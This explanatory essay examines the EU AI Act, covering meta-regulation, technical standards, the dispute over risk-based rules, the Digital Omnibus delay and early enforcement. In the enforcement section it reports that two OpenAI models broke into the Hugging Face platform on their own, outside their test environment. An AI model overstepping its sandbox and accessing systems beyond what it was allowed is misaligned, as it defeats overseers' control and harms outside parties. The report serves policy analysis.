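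They expect this approach to reduce the detailed work authorities have to do, let providers apply their own expertise, and let firms adapt their controls as technology changes. But the system depends on cooperation. Firms may misread the Act or evade it, and they judge for themselves how their products affect other people's rights. Authorities that leave the details to firms may also fail to build enough expertise of their own.

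The chapter describes the Act as both flexible and burdensome. It can be both because a firm that may choose its own method has to develop, document and defend it. A small company might find a fixed checklist cheaper. How heavy the burden is, and whether it makes systems safer, are empirical questions. Restrepo Amariles and Troussel offer no data on costs or compliance, and could hardly have done so, since the high-risk duties did not yet apply when the chapter appeared in August 2025.

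### Who writes the detailed rules

Restrepo Amariles and Troussel use the term "co-drafting" for the way several groups add detail to the Act. The Commission issues guidelines, and standards bodies write technical standards. The AI Office organises codes of practice for general-purpose models, with contributions from providers, academics and civil society. Firms add their internal policies. Restrepo Amariles and Troussel believe this keeps the rules adaptable and makes the people bound by them more willing to comply.

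In support, they cite *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024), a much more critical article by two researchers at Télécom Paris. The European standards bodies are private associations, and experts take part through national organisations that charge a membership fee. The European bodies also adopt much of their material from international ones. Almost a third of the publications of CEN, the main European body, come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where industry is the largest group of stakeholders.

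Gornet and Maxwell regard harmonised standards as almost compulsory in practice, because proving compliance without them is harder and usually costs more. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law.

This weakens the argument that the Act leaves firms much discretion. If nearly every provider follows the same standard, the committee that wrote it has made many of the decisions, though how many depends on what the standard requires. The recruitment company can choose its own threshold if the standard requires only a documented test for bias, but not if it caps the difference between men's and women's success rates.

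Gornet and Maxwell also argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint and compare it with a limit, but discrimination depends on context, and a court ultimately has to decide. Software that prefers applicants with a driving licence may be lawful when hiring delivery drivers but discriminatory when hiring cashiers. The recruitment company could follow every standard, affix the CE mark and still lose a discrimination case. They still think standards can encourage good practice. Restrepo Amariles and Troussel adopt the point about cooperation but do not answer the objection about rights.

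### The dispute over "risk-based"

Tobias Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, also doubts that one coherent idea of risk underlies the Act. In his chapter of the Trier volume, he counts at least 776 references to risk in the Act and its annexes, but only two legal distinctions based on it. One separates high-risk systems from all others, and the other separates general-purpose models with systemic risk from those without. Official presentations often show a pyramid that also includes "unacceptable", "limited" and "minimal" risk, but these are not legal categories.

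The meaning of risk also changes between articles of the Act. The recruitment software is high-risk because of its intended use. Before the sale, the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Afterwards, an authority may still decide that the software "presents a risk". Mahler calls this a "risk-regulatory cacophony" and suggests that a neutral term such as "regulated AI systems" would have caused less confusion. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, yet he found no such estimates behind the list of high-risk uses. He sees the list as the product of political negotiation, which he considers legitimate.

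Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a law on AI should be risk-based and that the AI Act often is not. The Commission admitted that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and relied heavily on public consultations. The Act's list of high-risk areas can cover harmless tools, such as a program that finds duplicate records, unless the provider documents that an exemption applies. The Act also generally takes no account of AI's benefits. Under EU law on medical devices, a manufacturer may justify a model that nobody can fully explain if its benefits outweigh the risks. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows this.

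Ebers proposes correcting the Act while applying it, through Commission guidelines, changes to the list and better standards. He discloses that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported his research, and he describes the work as independent. Readers can check most of his criticisms against the Act, but his preference for weighing benefits and reducing burdens also suits that industry. Weighing benefits is hard to reconcile with his argument that a violation of fundamental rights is not a matter of degree. If he is right about that, a benefit to society cannot simply cancel out discrimination against an applicant.

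These disagreements depend partly on what "risk-based" means. The Act is risk-based in the sense that some uses carry more duties than others, but Mahler and Ebers have good reasons to say that it is not if the term means that lawmakers measured the risks and set the duties accordingly.

The practical difference is in how they understand proportionality. For Ebers, it means that the law should not burden firms more than its aims require. Restrepo Amariles and Baquero wanted a test that protects people from needless limits on their rights. These aims can conflict. Less paperwork would cut the recruitment company's costs, but it might also remove the records a rejected applicant needs to show that the software was biased.

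## The Act in application, 2025 to 2026

When Restrepo Amariles and Troussel published their chapter in August 2025, only the first parts of the AI Act applied. The eight original bans had taken effect that February, along with a duty to ensure staff understand the AI they work with. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The high-risk requirements, on which the meta-regulation thesis mainly rests, were due a year later, but the EU postponed them days before the deadline.

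| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment |
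| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### Advice to firms and the public

Before the Act existed, Restrepo Amariles wrote a 2022 article for a general audience in Forbes on whether the world could agree on rules for AI. The article grew out of a conference called "Transatlantic Dialogue on Humanity and AI Regulation". According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director Cited in Article on the Challenges of Global Regulation* (2022), it explained that cultural differences make universal rules difficult. The United States concentrates on transparency and non-discrimination, and the EU on data privacy and fundamental rights.

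In HEC Paris' *Can the EU Act Shape or Shake Business and Innovation?* (2025), Baquero explained the Act to managers. He mainly advised firms to work out how risky their AI is, and which duties follow, before launching in the EU. He added that much about the specific duties was still undefined.

His HEC Paris masterclass, *Decoding the EU AI Act for Business*, uses three scandals to explain why the EU regulates AI. Clearview collected billions of facial images from the internet without permission. During the pandemic, the British government predicted exam results with an algorithm that favoured pupils from private schools. The UK Post Office's Horizon software produced accounting errors that led to wrongful prosecutions.

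HEC had asked viewers whether the Act risked slowing Europe down compared with the United States and China. Baquero said that a majority answered yes, but 36% said that regulation and innovation can go together and another 17% put ethical values first, so at most 47% can have answered yes. He thought other things hold Europe back more, including strict insolvency laws, limited venture capital, difficulty attracting foreign talent and a low tolerance of business failure. He referred to evidence but did not name a study. He may be right about the past, but nobody could yet measure the effect of the high-risk duties.

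Baquero also pointed out weaknesses in the Act. Like Gornet and Maxwell, he was concerned about industry's influence in the standards bodies, and he added that a large company's profits may outweigh a fine. People harmed by an AI system must seek compensation under other laws.

Other speakers discussed the Act at an HEC forum in October 2025, reported in HEC Paris' *AI on the Fault Line*. Daniel Sokol, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that rules written in advance can misjudge the risks, citing the Act's first drafts, which did not anticipate generative AI. Christophe Pérignon, a finance professor at HEC, wants firms to check algorithms for side effects before release, monitor them afterwards and recall them if problems appear, as is done with medicines.

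Xitong Li, the HEC professor who organised the forum, presented an experiment with a German savings bank. Customers were much more likely to follow an AI's investment advice when a human adviser oversaw it, and their returns were better than with AI alone. Li warned against generalising from one bank. Greater trust helps customers only if the overseer catches bad advice, and the recruiters and lenders in Gaudeul's experiment often failed to do so.

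The agricultural trader Louis Dreyfus Company told the forum that it does not use models whose workings it does not clearly understand. Meta-regulation relies on this kind of internal rule, which goes further than the Act because the Act does not ban such models outright. In its report on the forum, HEC also told companies that no pause in the Act's timetable was coming, but the Commission proposed one the following month.

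### Disclosing the use of ChatGPT at work

Internal rules must also cover how employees use general-purpose tools. *GPT in the Loop* (2024), by Yang, Allen and colleagues including Restrepo Amariles and Troussel, studied this at a large consulting firm.

Two master's students, hired as junior analysts, wrote four research briefs for fictitious clients, first without AI and then again with help from ChatGPT 3.5. In June 2023, 45 of the firm's managers signed up for a training session, and 27 completed the experiment. Each manager rated both versions of two briefs. The 16 managers in one classroom knew which version ChatGPT had helped with, and the 11 in the other did not.

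The uninformed managers could not tell the versions apart and suspected ChatGPT use in 77% of cases for both versions. Even the informed managers suspected it in 41% of cases where the analysts had not used it. Managers strongly preferred that analysts disclose their use of ChatGPT (4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5) but were about 0.7 points less willing to disclose their own use to their supervisors.

According to the abstract, disclosing the use of ChatGPT improved the content's evaluation, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. Informed managers would have put about 13 percentage points more of the content into a client pitch, whether or not ChatGPT had been used. Another difference between the two classrooms could also explain this gap. Because the ChatGPT version was always a revision, any improvement in it may have come partly from the extra work. Yang and colleagues call the results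 preliminary.

A larger analysis, *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result. It used responses from 92 managers and found that work done with ChatGPT received better ratings, but that this advantage disappeared when managers knew ChatGPT had been used. The HEC Paris press release (2025) gives a sample of 130, the number of managers who enrolled. It also reports that managers who knew ChatGPT had been used undervalued the analysts' effort, so analysts could benefit from hiding their use of it.

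The researchers recommend that firms make disclosure of AI use mandatory, monitor that use, share the risks between managers and employees, and reward the effort of people who work with AI. Without the reward, a disclosure rule would penalise honest employees. The AI Act does not generally require analysts to tell a manager that they used ChatGPT to help with a brief, so the firm has to decide whether to require it. A manager who does not know that AI was used cannot give the text the extra checks needed to catch invented facts.

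The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used a model from 2022, and only four of the 27 managers in the first analysis had ever used ChatGPT for work. The incentive to hide AI use may have weakened as such tools have become common, or it may have survived where managers still judge work by how long it seems to have taken.

### What firms reported in 2025

Restrepo Amariles and Troussel had warned that firms might misread or evade the Act, that compliance could be a burden, and that authorities might lack expertise. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides some early evidence on the first two points. The white paper draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, and on a workshop with 15 participants. The sample covers banking, health care, manufacturing and other sectors,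 but it is too small to show how common a problem is. Companies describing their compliance costs also have an interest in lighter rules.

Most interviewees supported the Act's aims. Their main complaint was that it overlaps with other EU laws. The online bank N26 estimated that German banking rules already require about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment. A medical technology company feared that the same product would have to pass two separate and possibly conflicting assessments. An association of small digital firms said that testing for bias may require data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts.

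This complicates the case for letting firms design their own controls. A bank with a good risk management system should be able to extend it to AI, and the Act allows this in several places. But the bank gains little from this freedom if it still has to prove the same thing twice in different formats. Small firms often have no such system to extend. The head of one start-up said that a company making high-risk devices must hire a regulatory officer "from day one".

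Some companies said they avoided high-risk AI altogether, even when this meant losing business. Others reported hesitant customers and investors. These accounts suggest that the Act does discourage some projects, contrary to the more reassuring part of Baquero's answer. They do not show whether the Act matters more than insolvency law or a lack of capital, or whether the abandoned projects would have been safe.

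Compliance also appeared uneven. Maria Zerhusen of the company Empion said firms that take the Act seriously are at a disadvantage because others "simply ignore it" while there are no authorities to enforce it. Civil society organisations worried that providers would use vague definitions to classify their systems as lower-risk. Neither claim includes a count of firms, but both fit the danger that Restrepo Amariles and Troussel described.

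### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The companies wanted more time, while civil society organisations feared that an extension would reopen the whole Act. The companies largely got their way with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most high-risk duties had been due six days later.

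The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and national authorities, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The recruitment software company now has until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than planned. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI have an extra year.

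The delay supports Gornet and Maxwell's argument that the standards are almost compulsory in practice. If most providers could comply another way at a reasonable cost, the lack of standards would have been a weak reason to postpone the duties.

The Omnibus also changed the duties themselves:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Firms had to ensure a sufficient level among staff | Firms must support its development, with no guaranteed level |
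| Quality management | Simplified version for the smallest firms | Simplified version for all small and medium-sized firms |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Providers of high-risk systems could use it under strict conditions | Deployers and providers of other systems can too |
| Systems exempt from the high-risk rules | Provider registers the system and documents why it is exempt | Provider does the same, with a shorter registration |

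The change on sensitive data addresses the dilemma over bias testing. The retailer that uses recruitment software could now process data on applicants' ethnic origin to check for discrimination, if no other data would work and the retailer protects the data and later deletes them. But the retailer has no duty to run this check. The new literacy rule weakens the legal case for the company AI policies that Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues had linked to the original literacy duty.

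The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If the recruitment company lawfully sells its software before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares firms from certifying old products again. It also gives them a reason to launch early, and applicants assessed by the old version get less protection than those assessed by a competitor's new one.

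The EU moved the AI requirements for machinery into the separate law on machines, which should remove one of the overlaps that companies had complained about. The Commission may also limit duties under the Act where another product law already gives equivalent protection. These changes address the problem that Hacker and colleagues considered most serious, but the white paper appeared only weeks before the Commission's proposal, and there is no sign that it prompted the changes.

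The preamble refers to proportionality mainly to explain why smaller firms need lighter duties, which is close to how Ebers uses the term. The Omnibus does not introduce the proportionality test that Restrepo Amariles and Baquero had proposed, but its ban on non-consensual intimate images strengthens protection in another way.

### Supervision and enforcement

The evidence is clearest for the third danger, weak authorities. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up supervision. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Without a contact point, it is harder for companies and applicants to know whom to ask, though the country may still have competent inspectors.

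At EU level, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the office enough staff and expertise. It also gives the office more work, including supervising AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

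An incident in July 2026 showed how much the office depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who is responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Providers of models with systemic risk already had a duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

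The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* linked the first test of these powers to incidents at AI labs. A request for information is an early step and does not mean a provider has broken the law.

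Voluntary cooperation has been easier to obtain. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. This somewhat supports Restrepo Amariles and Troussel's view that firms accept rules more readily when they help to write them, although signing a code is much easier than following it. There is still no comparable evidence for high-risk systems, because providers' self-assessments are not due until the end of 2027.

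### Influence on policy

The group's public advice on the Act mostly addressed managers. Restrepo Amariles's work with the European Commission does not show that he shaped a particular law or guideline. The preamble to the Omnibus attributes its changes to experience with the Act and consultations with stakeholders. It names no scholars, but EU legislation normally doesn't, so the omission does not show whether the group had any influence. Academic citations would not show this either, because scholars often cite work that no lawmaker has read, and lawmakers can adopt ideas without citing them.
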